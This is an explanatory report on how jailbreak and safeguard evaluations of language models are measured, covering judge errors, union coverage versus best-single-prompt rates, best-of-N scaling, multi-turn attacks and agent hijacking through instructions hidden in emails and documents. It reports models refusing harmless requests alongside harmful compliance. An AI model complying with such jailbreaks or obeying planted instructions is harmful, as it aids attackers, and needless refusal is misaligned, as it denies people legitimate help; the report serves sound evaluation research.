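False flags matter more as a model gets safer. If the developer reduces the harmful answers from 10 to 1, the first judge flags 5.85% of answers, and about 85% of those flags are false. The reported rate falls by little more than half, even though harmful answers fell by 90%. Small differences between two well-defended models may therefore be mostly due to the judge's errors.

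Evaluators who know t and f can work backwards:

h = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For the first judge, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or the correct 10%. Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. Here that gives 9%, because it removes the false flags but does not restore the harmful answer the judge missed.

Both corrections assume that the judge makes errors as often in the test as it did when it was checked. This assumption can fail badly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry and academic consortium, tested eight open-weight models and reported unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of jailbroken ones. It also reported that, compared with human labels, its judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error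 rates, the judge would have flagged about 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe, which is twice the rate reported for jailbroken requests.

These figures cannot all describe the same answers. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe-answer rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even a perfectly safe one. The 18.65% is below that minimum, so the formula gives a negative share of harmful answers. The judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the human-labelled set, which consisted of 859 answers to only 15 requests. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the unsafe-answer rates as precise and to compare models with one another instead. Such comparisons are safer, though they acknowledge that the judge's errors may vary from model to model.

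### Measuring detail separately

CAISI's graders decided whether each answer to the cyber and biology questions fully complied. They also used a rubric written for each question to measure the percentage of request-relevant keywords the answer contained. An answer with 12 of a rubric's 20 keywords would score 60%. This is almost the opposite of searching for refusal phrases, because these keywords are signs of a substantive answer.

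In both subjects, CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who gets past a refusal may still receive less information than the plain request would have produced. CAISI does not explain why. The role or format that a jailbreak imposes may leave less room for substantive detail, or the jailbreak may make the model refuse some requests it would otherwise have answered. A test that recorded only refusals would detect any extra refusals but miss the loss of detail in the remaining answers.

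A keyword count is still a crude measure, because an answer can include all the right terms and connect them wrongly, or give useful help in words the rubric does not list. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 gave more detailed biology answers than the American models, but it did not check the answers for accuracy, so the finding does not show that they would have helped anyone.

Maple and colleagues use a judge that gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it offers. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so an approving answer with no usable instructions can get the same verdict as a disapproving answer that includes them. This makes sense for a company that wants its chatbot neither to approve of harm nor to help with it, but somebody assessing misuse should look at the scores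 for practical help.

### Rubrics for individual requests

A judge has an easier task when an expert has already decided what a harmful answer to each request would contain. Huang and colleagues wrote an average of 4.3 scoring points for each of 200 requests, covering the things an answer must name and the steps it must explain. The judge only checks whether each point is present. Some attacks with reported success rates above 90% did much worse on this test, where the best attack reached about 30%.

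Part of that fall comes from a change in the measure. The older figures usually count successful requests, while Huang and colleagues average the share of points that each answer covers. If every answer to an attack covered three of ten points, the attack would score 30% on their measure but could score 100% with a grader that accepts any relevant help.

FORTRESS, the benchmark by Knight and colleagues, applies the same idea to national security and public safety. Its 500 public prompts, written by experienced human red-teamers, cover chemical, biological and other weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime and fraud. It leaves out hacking, partly because the designers found it hard to set objective risk thresholds. Each prompt comes with 4 to 7 yes-or-no questions about the model's answer, such as whether it gives instructions for carrying out a particular kind of attack.

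Three language models from different companies answer every question about a response, and the majority answer counts. If a prompt has six questions and the majority answer is yes for three, the response scores 50 out of 100. The tested model's risk score is its average over all 500 prompts. Knight and colleagues compared the majority answers with human ones and found 92.0% precision and 93.9% recall.

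### Refusals of harmless requests

Like the Artificial Analysis index, FORTRESS tests for excessive refusal. It pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. One pair concerns a famous robbery in Boston in 1950. In the adversarial prompt, the evaluators ask the model to restage the robbery with modern technology and explain how the thieves defeat the security systems. In the harmless one, they ask only for an account of what happened. A single, cheaper model judges whether the answer to the harmless prompt is a refusal. A simple check for refusal is appropriate here because refusal is what the evaluators want to measure.

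| Model | Risk score, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |

Models with lower risk scores generally refused more harmless requests, but the size of this tradeoff varied. Mixtral refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Qwen, although their risk scores were almost the same. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores provide little evidence about the models people download now.

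The harmless prompts in FORTRESS may not reveal every kind of excessive refusal. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. Three of the eight models in their benchmark, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken requests than to plain ones. Such training may be the cause, but the models may also have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand the answers. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help separate these explanations.

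### Human experts and correct answers

Evaluators check automatic graders against people, who are given the same request and answer with written guidance, and assign a label or a score. People are slow and expensive, and they disagree. When nine reviewers graded the same 40 answers for Maple and colleagues, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.63 on practical help and 0.54 on the attitude score. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the set, so nobody can tell how often a second person would have disagreed.

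A human label also covers only what the reviewer was asked to judge. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to assess whether the model had complied, not whether its answer would work, so malicious code that would never run could count as harmful. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their red-teamers, though experienced, lack the deep specialist knowledge of real malicious actors. A judge that agreed perfectly with either group could still give high scores to useless answers.

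*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes comparing each answer with a reference, so that the grade depends on accuracy and substance. The difficulty then is obtaining a correct reference, which evaluators would also have to keep secret for dangerous subjects.

Correctness is easiest to check when a computer can test the result. ExploitBench measures what a finished exploit does, using 16 markers of progress that run from reaching the flawed code to taking control of the program. Most questions about biology have no such automatic check. Someone with the right training has to judge whether the answer is sound, and may need laboratory work to be sure.

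## What worst-case performance across prompts measures

Even with a perfect grader, evaluators have to decide how to combine its verdicts. If they try 30 requests with each of 30 jailbreaks, they get 900 verdicts, but they will probably publish only one or two figures. They can calculate those figures in several standard ways, and the same model can look fairly safe under one and nearly defenceless under another.

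### Four statistics from one table

Put the verdicts in a table with a row for each request r and a column for each prompt a. A prompt here means a jailbreak, or any other wording, that evaluators can apply to every request. Let s(r,a) be 1 if the model answers request r under prompt a, and 0 if it does not. With n requests and k prompts, evaluators can calculate four statistics:

| Statistic | Formula | Meaning |
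|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/nk) Σᵣ Σₐ s(r,a) | Share of all cells that contain a 1 |
| Best-single-prompt rate | maxₐ (1/n) Σᵣ s(r,a) | Largest column mean |
| Union coverage | (1/n) Σᵣ maxₐ s(r,a) | Share of rows that contain at least one 1 |
| Any success | maxᵣ maxₐ s(r,a) | 1 if there is a 1 anywhere in the table |

Evaluators calculate the best-single-prompt rate by averaging each prompt's results over all the requests and then picking the prompt with the highest average. For union coverage, they pick the best prompt for each request before averaging.

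For any table,

mean ≤ best-single-prompt rate ≤ union coverage

The left-hand inequality holds because the mean is the average of the column means, and an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. For the right-hand one, every row with a 1 in the best column contains at least one success, so union coverage counts at least as many requests as the best prompt does.

Here is a small example with four requests and three prompts:

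| Request | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Under any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share answered | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Four of the 12 cells contain a 1, so the mean is 33%. The same 12 answers give a best-single-prompt rate of 50% and union coverage of 75%.

The column means alone don't determine union coverage. If prompt 3 had worked on request 4 instead of request 3, every column mean would be the same, but union coverage would be 100%. If prompts 2 and 3 had both worked only on request 1, union coverage would be 50%. In general, union coverage lies between the largest column mean and the sum of the column means (or 100%, if the sum exceeds 100%).

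This range can be very wide. CAISI reported a best-single-prompt rate for its 30 malicious cyber requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of its 30 jailbreaks had worked on two requests. Union coverage could then be anything from two requests to all 30. Readers can know the union coverage only if evaluators publish the whole table of results, or at least the union.

The distinction comes from earlier research on image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to a picture to make the software mislabel it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, described an extreme case with n pictures and n attacks, in which each attack fools the classifier on a different picture. The best single attack succeeds on 1/n of the pictures, but together the attacks fool the classifier on all of them. With 1,000 pictures, these success rates would be 0.1% and 100%.

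*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends taking the best attack for each picture, but adds that the strongest single attack often does almost as well. Researchers who test language models have found much larger gaps between the two.

### The attacker behind each statistic

The mean is the expected result for someone who picks a jailbreak from the list at random and uses it once. Few determined attackers do this, but it roughly describes a person who copies an old jailbreak from a forum without knowing whether it still works.

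The best-single-prompt rate measures how often an attacker would succeed if they knew which jailbreak works best on the model and used it for every request. It fits cases where one person posts a jailbreak and thousands of others paste their own requests into it.

Union coverage corresponds to an attacker who tries every jailbreak on the list on each request until one works. Goodfellow points out that this attacker must be able to make many attempts and see the results. A company can make that difficult by banning users who are obviously doing this. Nobody can ban the owner of a private copy of an open-weight model, so union coverage is usually the more realistic of the two maximums for open weights.

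The "any success" statistic records whether at least one attempt got past the safeguards, and it does not represent any particular attacker. It shows only that the safeguards can fail, which may be all that a developer looking for faults to fix needs to know. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that much red-teaming is meant to show that a failure is possible and does not need to measure how often failures occur. Nearly every model will fail at least once given enough requests and prompts, so the statistic is of little use for comparing models.

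### How large the gap is in practice

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured all of these statistics, except any success, on three small open-weight models. Most jailbreak attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds of conversation, and their May 2026 paper criticises the common practice of publishing the result for only one combination of them.

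Maple, Kumar and Tapwal tested two kinds of attack. In the first, a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. They tried three sets of instructions for the rewriting model, each with one, two or three rounds, for nine configurations. The second attack disguises the request in a code that the target has just learned from examples, and they tried 36 configurations of it. They used the same 100 requests throughout, drawn from all seven harm categories of the public benchmark HarmBench, and the same classifier graded every answer.

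| Attack | Model | Configurations | Mean | Best configuration | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Code | Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Code | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Union coverage exceeded the best configuration's success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points. The Llama result probably matters most to someone reading a safety report. At least one configuration got through on 43 of the 100 requests, but the best single configuration succeeded on only 17%, which on its own suggests that the model resists this attack fairly well.

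The gap between the mean and the best configuration was also large. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration of the code attack succeeded five times as often as the average one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose reporting this as a fraction,

(best − mean) / best

which is 0 when every configuration does equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. It was between 0.80 and 0.86 for the code attack on all three models, and 0.31 and 0.43 for the rewriting attack on the two models they tested.

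These models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the gaps may differ for the open-weight models that worry governments. Union coverage also includes the grader's false flags from every configuration.

### How a maximum grows with the number of tries

Part of the gap between the best configuration and the union may come simply from making more attempts. Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

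1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 2%, this gives 45% after 30 tries and 87% after 100. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 2% and 87% for the same model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. The methods had attack success rates of 89% and 31%, and the researchers who ran the comparison concluded that the first was more effective. For that method, they had generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but for the second they had generated only one. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent answers would include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

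They also tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B 160 requests from another group's study of 17 jailbreak methods, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a high randomness setting. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak method had scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries per request, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two groups used different graders, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. Many of the requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the 83% is a poor measure of danger. But it shows that researchers who claim success for a new jailbreak after 50 tries should first check how often the model complies when the plain request is repeated 50 times.

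The same check is missing from the May 2026 paper. When Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ran the rewriting attack on Mistral-7B for one round, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If their successes had been independent, the union would have been

1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49%

and the measured union was 48%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal take the gap as evidence that the three sets of instructions complement each other, with each working on requests that the others miss. This may be so, but three runs of the best set might have done about as well, provided the results vary at random from one run to the next. They report no such repeated runs. An attacker would gain either way, but the explanation matters to a defender, because there is no point in studying the differences between three jailbreaks if the gain came from asking three times.

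### Why real tries are correlated

The code attack on Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. If its 36 configurations had succeeded independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 64% of requests, given their individual rates. The measured figure was 43%, because successes tended to fall on the same requests.

The first of two likely reasons is that prompts resemble each other. If ten jailbreaks all ask the model to play a villain in a story, and the developer has trained it to resist that approach, all ten will probably fail together. A table with results for thirty jailbreaks may therefore cover only a handful of different techniques.

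Some requests are also easier than others. Whichever jailbreak the attacker uses, a model may almost always answer a request for an insulting poem and almost never answer one for a nerve agent. Suppose the average success rate over 100 requests is 2% per try. If every request has a 2% chance on each try, about 87 of them will be answered within 100 tries. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2%, but only two will be answered, however many times the attacker tries.

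To handle this, let θᵣ be the chance of success per try on request r. The expected union coverage after N independent tries on each request is then the average of

1 − (1 − θᵣ)ᴺ

over all the requests. This is never more than the result of putting the average rate into the simple formula, and it can be far less.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied how this average grows. They ran three automated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, and GPT-4.1-mini, a closed one, using 159 requests from HarmBench. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals was less effective on the first try than one that adds a computer-generated suffix. It overtook the suffix attack by 15 tries, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffix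 attack. An evaluator who tried each attack only once would have been wrong about which works better over many tries.

Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the result of 1,000 tries from 100. The obvious method, using each request's observed success rate as θᵣ, was wrong by 12 percentage points on average, and every error was an underestimate. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimated rate of zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. Many such requests have a small chance of success that shows up only after several hundred tries.

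Their own method estimates how the chance of success varies across requests, and its average error was 1.7 points. In this model, the share of requests with no success after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the target model, the grader and the requests. If α is 0.4, ten times as many tries reduces that share to about 40% of its previous size. The share falls much more slowly than the simple formula predicts, but few requests remain unanswered in the end.

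### Comparing models tested with different lists

Evaluators cannot fairly compare two union coverages if they used prompt lists of different lengths. If two equally robust models each have an independent 2% chance of complying with each prompt, an evaluator who uses 30 prompts would report 45% coverage for one, and an evaluator who uses 100 would report 87% for the other. The best-single-prompt rate has the same problem, because adding a prompt to a list can raise the maximum but never lower it.

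The mean also depends on which configurations are tested. In the code attack on Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Removing them would triple the mean from 2.7% to 8.1%, but the best configuration would stay at 17% and union coverage at 43%. A developer could therefore lower the mean by adding jailbreaks that no longer work.

Evaluators who have the full table can correct for the number of prompts. Suppose that k prompts were tried on a request and c of them succeeded. If an attacker picks j of the k prompts at random, the chance that at least one of them works is

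1 − C(k − c, j) / C(k, j)

where C(x, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from x (and is zero when j is larger than x). Feng and colleagues describe the same formula from research on code generation, where programmers want to know how often at least one of several attempts solves a problem. Averaging it over the requests gives the union coverage to expect from a shorter list.

For the table of four requests and three prompts, the formula gives 33% for one prompt, 58% for two and 75% for three. The one-prompt figure is the mean and the three-prompt figure is the full union coverage, so the two statistics are the ends of a single curve. An evaluator with 100 prompts could use such a curve to find the expected result for 30 and compare it with somebody else's 30-prompt test.

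This correction adjusts only for the length of the list. Thirty versions of one trick are a weaker test than 30 different tricks, and a list that researchers compiled by attacking one model may be unfairly strong against that model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against reporting that model A is more robust against attack X and model B against attack Y, because readers can't use that result to choose between the models. The remedy is to run every attack on both models and compare how often at least one attack succeeds against each.

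### Choosing and scoring the best prompt on the same requests

The best-single-prompt rate also tends to overstate how well that prompt works, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose evaluators try 30 jailbreaks on 30 requests each, and every jailbreak has a true success rate of 10%. A jailbreak will succeed three times on average, but some will succeed five or six times by chance. If the results for different jailbreaks are independent, the most successful of the 30 will score about 22% on average, but its rate on new requests will still be 10%.

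*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why this happens even though prompting does not train the model. The researcher uses the test to choose a prompt, which favours prompts that happened to do well on those items.

The size of the error depends on how much the prompts really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula for a similar case, in which a system generates several candidate changes and keeps the one that measures best. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates and the noise in the measurements, and it shrinks as real differences account for more of the spread between candidates. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal found one configuration of the code attack at 81% on Mistral-7B and the average at 16%, and luck can explain only a small part of that gap. The error would be a much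 greater concern for a model whose 30 jailbreaks all scored between 0% and 10% on 30 requests, since noise alone could explain most of that range.

The usual solution is to choose the prompt on one set of requests and score it on another, as CAISI did in its hijacking tests. With only 30 requests, splitting them in half leaves only 15 for the score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes better use of the data by splitting it repeatedly and assessing the whole procedure of choosing and scoring.

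Union coverage does not have this bias. It assumes an attacker who searches the list again for each request, so the results on one request don't affect the score of another. If the requests are a fair sample, their union coverage is an unbiased estimate of what the same list would achieve on other requests of that kind.

The winner's curse also affects published safety rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies capability leaderboards, finds that among equally good models, scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. By the same reasoning, the top-ranked model in a safety index is probably a little less safe than its score indicates, especially if several others are close behind.

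### What zero successes can show

The most reassuring result an evaluator can report is that nothing worked. How reassuring it should be depends on the number of independent trials. For 30 trials, as with CAISI's cyber requests, a true success rate of up to about 9.5% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For n trials, the same calculation puts the limit at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n trials produce no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 trials without a success to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

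If the true rate were at the 9.5% limit, an attacker who made another 30 independent tries would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. This is because the limit is defined as the rate at which 30 failures in a row happen only 5% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator sends 30 requests under each of 30 jailbreaks and sees no success. To estimate what share of similar requests the model would answer under at least one of these jailbreaks, the evaluator has 30 trials, one per request, and the limit is again 9.5%. Counting all 900 results as trials would lower the limit to 3/900, or 0.3%, but the results are not independent, because each request and each jailbreak appears 30 times.

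The evaluator cannot calculate a valid limit on the chance that some other jailbreak would work. The formula requires a random sample, but public jailbreaks are only the ones that people have already invented and shared, and the developer may have trained the model against most of them. An attacker who invents a new jailbreak is not drawing from the same population, so the evaluator could not use even 3,000 failures with old jailbreaks to estimate the attacker's chance of success.

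### The case for reporting the worst case

Attackers choose their prompts, so a safeguard that works against most jailbreaks is little use if everyone can find the one that beats it. Goodfellow gives a hypothetical table in which three attacks cause errors 3%, 11% and 99% of the time. He argues that the defence has failed, even though it resists two of the attacks well, because no attacker would choose either of those two. Averaging the three figures to 38% would be misleading for the same reason.

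This argument supports reporting a maximum, but it doesn't establish which one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that the best single configuration understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker can switch configurations between requests. In their data, switching beats the best single configuration by at least 18 points.

Evaluators who try more jailbreaks tend to report higher worst-case figures. They can largely solve this problem by publishing the list of jailbreaks and the growth curve along with the total. Readers can then see whether union coverage was still climbing when the prompts ran out. If the last 20 of 100 jailbreaks added no requests, more of the same kind would probably add little. If each of them added another request, the total reflects when the evaluators stopped more than it reflects the model.

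Another objection is that a maximum doesn't show typical behaviour. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal imagine two attacks whose best configurations succeed 80% and 50% of the time. On their measure of the gap between best and mean, as a fraction of the best, the attacks score 0.8 and 0.2. The mean success rates must then be 16% and 40%, which reverses the ranking. Someone with time to tune an attack should prefer the first, while someone who has to use it untuned should prefer the second. A company that runs a public chatbot may care more about the mean, because most of its misbehaving users will try one thing and give up.

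Union coverage can also overstate what an attacker gains, because he must be able to recognise a good answer. An attacker with no training in biology may get five different protocols from five jailbreaks and not know which, if any, is right. Trying more prompts therefore doesn't give such attackers much more help.

The most serious limitation is that each of these maximums covers only the prompts the evaluators tried. The term "worst-case" makes this easy to forget, and "worst of the 30 jailbreaks we tried" would be more accurate, though clumsier.

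On balance, evaluators of open-weight models should report union coverage, because anyone with a private copy can try as many prompts as they like. They should also report the mean. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, since evaluators already need the verdicts to find the best prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't define attack success rate clearly, and that outsiders can seldom recalculate it without detailed records of each attempt. Publishing the table of verdicts would solve this, even if the requests and answers had to remain secret.

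### Other meanings of "worst case"

All the statistics above take the weights as fixed and vary the prompt. For an open-weight model, there is a worse worst case, in which the attacker varies the weights too. Let s(r,a,m) be 1 if version m of the model answers request r under prompt a, where m can be the original or any altered copy. Union coverage over both prompts and versions is

(1/n) Σᵣ maxₘ maxₐ s(r,a,m)

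which may be far higher than union coverage for the original alone, as with Larch, the invented model that resisted jailbreaks but not further training. To measure it, evaluators have to alter the model, for example by malicious fine-tuning.

Researchers who study capabilities use "worst case" in almost the opposite sense. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each question in a benchmark of everyday requests and scored a model on all eleven wordings. Each score estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the model's answer to GPT-4's. With the original wording, the open-weight model Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2%. Averaging its lowest score on each question gave 9.4%, and averaging its highest gave 54.9%.

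The worst case for an ordinary user is the 9.4%, because he might happen to choose a wording that the model handles badly. Somebody worried about misuse should look at the 54.9% instead, since an attacker will keep rewording a request until he gets a good answer. Measuring a dangerous skill by its lowest score over paraphrases would give a conservative estimate of the model's usefulness but seriously understate its danger.

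Cao and colleagues also found that the wording that worked worst for one of the seven models they tested was rarely the worst for the others. Their prompts were harmless questions, but the result suggests that evaluators are right to choose the most effective jailbreak separately for each model, as CAISI does.

Some capability studies vary the wording of a prompt to check whether results are stable, not to find the highest or lowest score. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how original a model's writing is, repeats its test with five rewordings of the prompt and checks whether the models' ranking changes and how far their scores move. The least stable model, Mistral Large 4, scored 5.16 with the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. This check is sensible when nobody is choosing the wording to get a particular result. In a safeguard test, an attacker's choice of wording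 matters, and a ranking that holds under the average wording may not hold under the one an attacker would pick.

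## How much attacker effort a test represents

A model may refuse a person who types one harmful question and gives up, but help one who runs an automated search overnight. An attack success rate therefore means little unless readers know how hard the evaluators tried. Published tests range from a single question with no follow-up to a search through a thousand combinations of known tricks.

### One question and no follow-up

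Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the test that represents the least attacker effort. The non-profit collected nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Its evaluators asked each question once, in English and without a jailbreak, and did not try again after a refusal. The questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 types of terrorist misuse that the organisation has listed.

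The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they began by refusing but then supplied the content. Tech Against Terrorism judged that about a third of all answers gave an attacker meaningful help beyond what a web search would easily turn up.

The evaluators framed each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no particular purpose, and with an innocent one such as research. An attacker can change the purpose from harm to research with one false sentence. When the evaluators made this change and left the technical content alone, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

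Two of the 27 models were altered versions of open-weight models. People other than the evaluators had removed the safety training and posted the altered models on mainstream hosting sites. The evaluators tested them alongside the ordinary versions, and the altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Including them lowers the overall refusal rate. The 25 ordinary models refused outright about 61% of the time, assuming all 27 gave the same number of answers.

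Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two altered builds and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. At this level of effort, some open-weight models do as well as closed ones. The benchmark can't separate models with similar scores, because it has only about 90 answers from each, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

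Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. This is right for attacker effort, since follow-up questions and jailbreaks can only add to what an attacker gets. However, grading errors could make the figures too high or too low.

### Conversations that adapt to the answers

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco, which sells AI security products, sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models. To test the effect of a persistent attacker, it then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model already more than two years old, to hold conversations with the same models, adjusting its messages to their replies. The conversations covered 96 harmful goals, used five conversational strategies and averaged 5 to 10 turns.

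| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |

The average success rate rose from 13% to 64%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the ratios between their reported rates range from 1.7 to 8.5.

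The models' ranking by resistance to attack also changed. Gemma was fifth of the eight on single prompts and first in conversation, while Phi-4 fell from joint first to fourth. A buyer who looked only at single prompts would have preferred Phi-4, although conversational attacks succeeded against it twice as often as against Gemma. Chang and colleagues credit Google's attention to safety for Gemma's result. But Gemma is by far the smallest model in the test, with only a billion parameters, and may instead have followed long conversations too poorly to give the help the attacker wanted.

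Part of the increase may come from repetition rather than clever persuasion, since eight exchanges give an attacker eight chances to succeed. If each were an independent try at the average single-prompt rate, attacks would succeed in about two-thirds of conversations, which is close to what Cisco measured. Real tries tend to fail together, so repetition probably explains less of the increase than this calculation suggests. Chang and colleagues could have checked by sending each single prompt several times, but they leave that for future research.

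Some of the gap between the two columns may reflect different requests rather than different effort, because Cisco drew the single prompts at random from its private database but defined the goals of the conversations separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted and graded the conversations. A newer model would probably have attacked more effectively and graded more accurately.

Cisco ran the test with its own commercial product, and the report recommends that companies buy the kind of protection Cisco sells, so Cisco gains if open-weight models look unsafe without it. The figures may still be right, but outsiders can't rerun the test without its prompts. The general finding that persistent attackers succeed more often is easy to believe, but someone else needs to confirm the exact size of the gap.

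### Success plotted against attempts

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured how success grows with the number of attacks tried. It tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent to follow. CAISI set up a simulated office with four malicious tasks and hid the instructions in emails, calendar events and documents.

CAISI began with 31 public attacks. For each model, task and hiding place, it found the most effective attack on one set of scenarios, then tested it on a separate set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a success rate of zero for that model.

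CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. It plotted the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of candidates tried. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. The earlier result of zero applied only to the published attacks. The evidence for the curves is limited because this part of the test covered only one task and one hiding place, with five runs.

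CAISI found a similar contrast in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks developed specifically for the new version were far more successful. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. An attacker who studies the target can do much more than one who tries a longer list of old attacks, so the number of attempts is an incomplete measure of effort.

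CAISI also helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants therefore needed about 17 times as many attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 as against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Open weights let a hijacker test attacks privately, an advantage these counts don't reflect. Suppose a company uses GLM-5.2 to sort its email. The company might notice and block an attacker who sent it hundreds of experimental messages. But he can download the same weights, search for a working message on his own machine and send the company only that one. The attack could still fail because the company's setup may differ from his, but nearly all of his failed attempts will have happened where the company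 couldn't see them.

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four closed models in July 2026 for universal jailbreaks, which they define as jailbreaks that work on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who finds one can reuse it for new requests at little extra cost.

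The evaluators collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program picked 1,000 combinations of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. The requests fell into five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the evaluators first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's 8 requests, they tested it on another 24, and if it passed that round, on the domain's full set of 72.

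| Model | Random combinations that worked, of 1,000 | Expert's combinations that worked, of 500 | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | estimated at over $14,200 |

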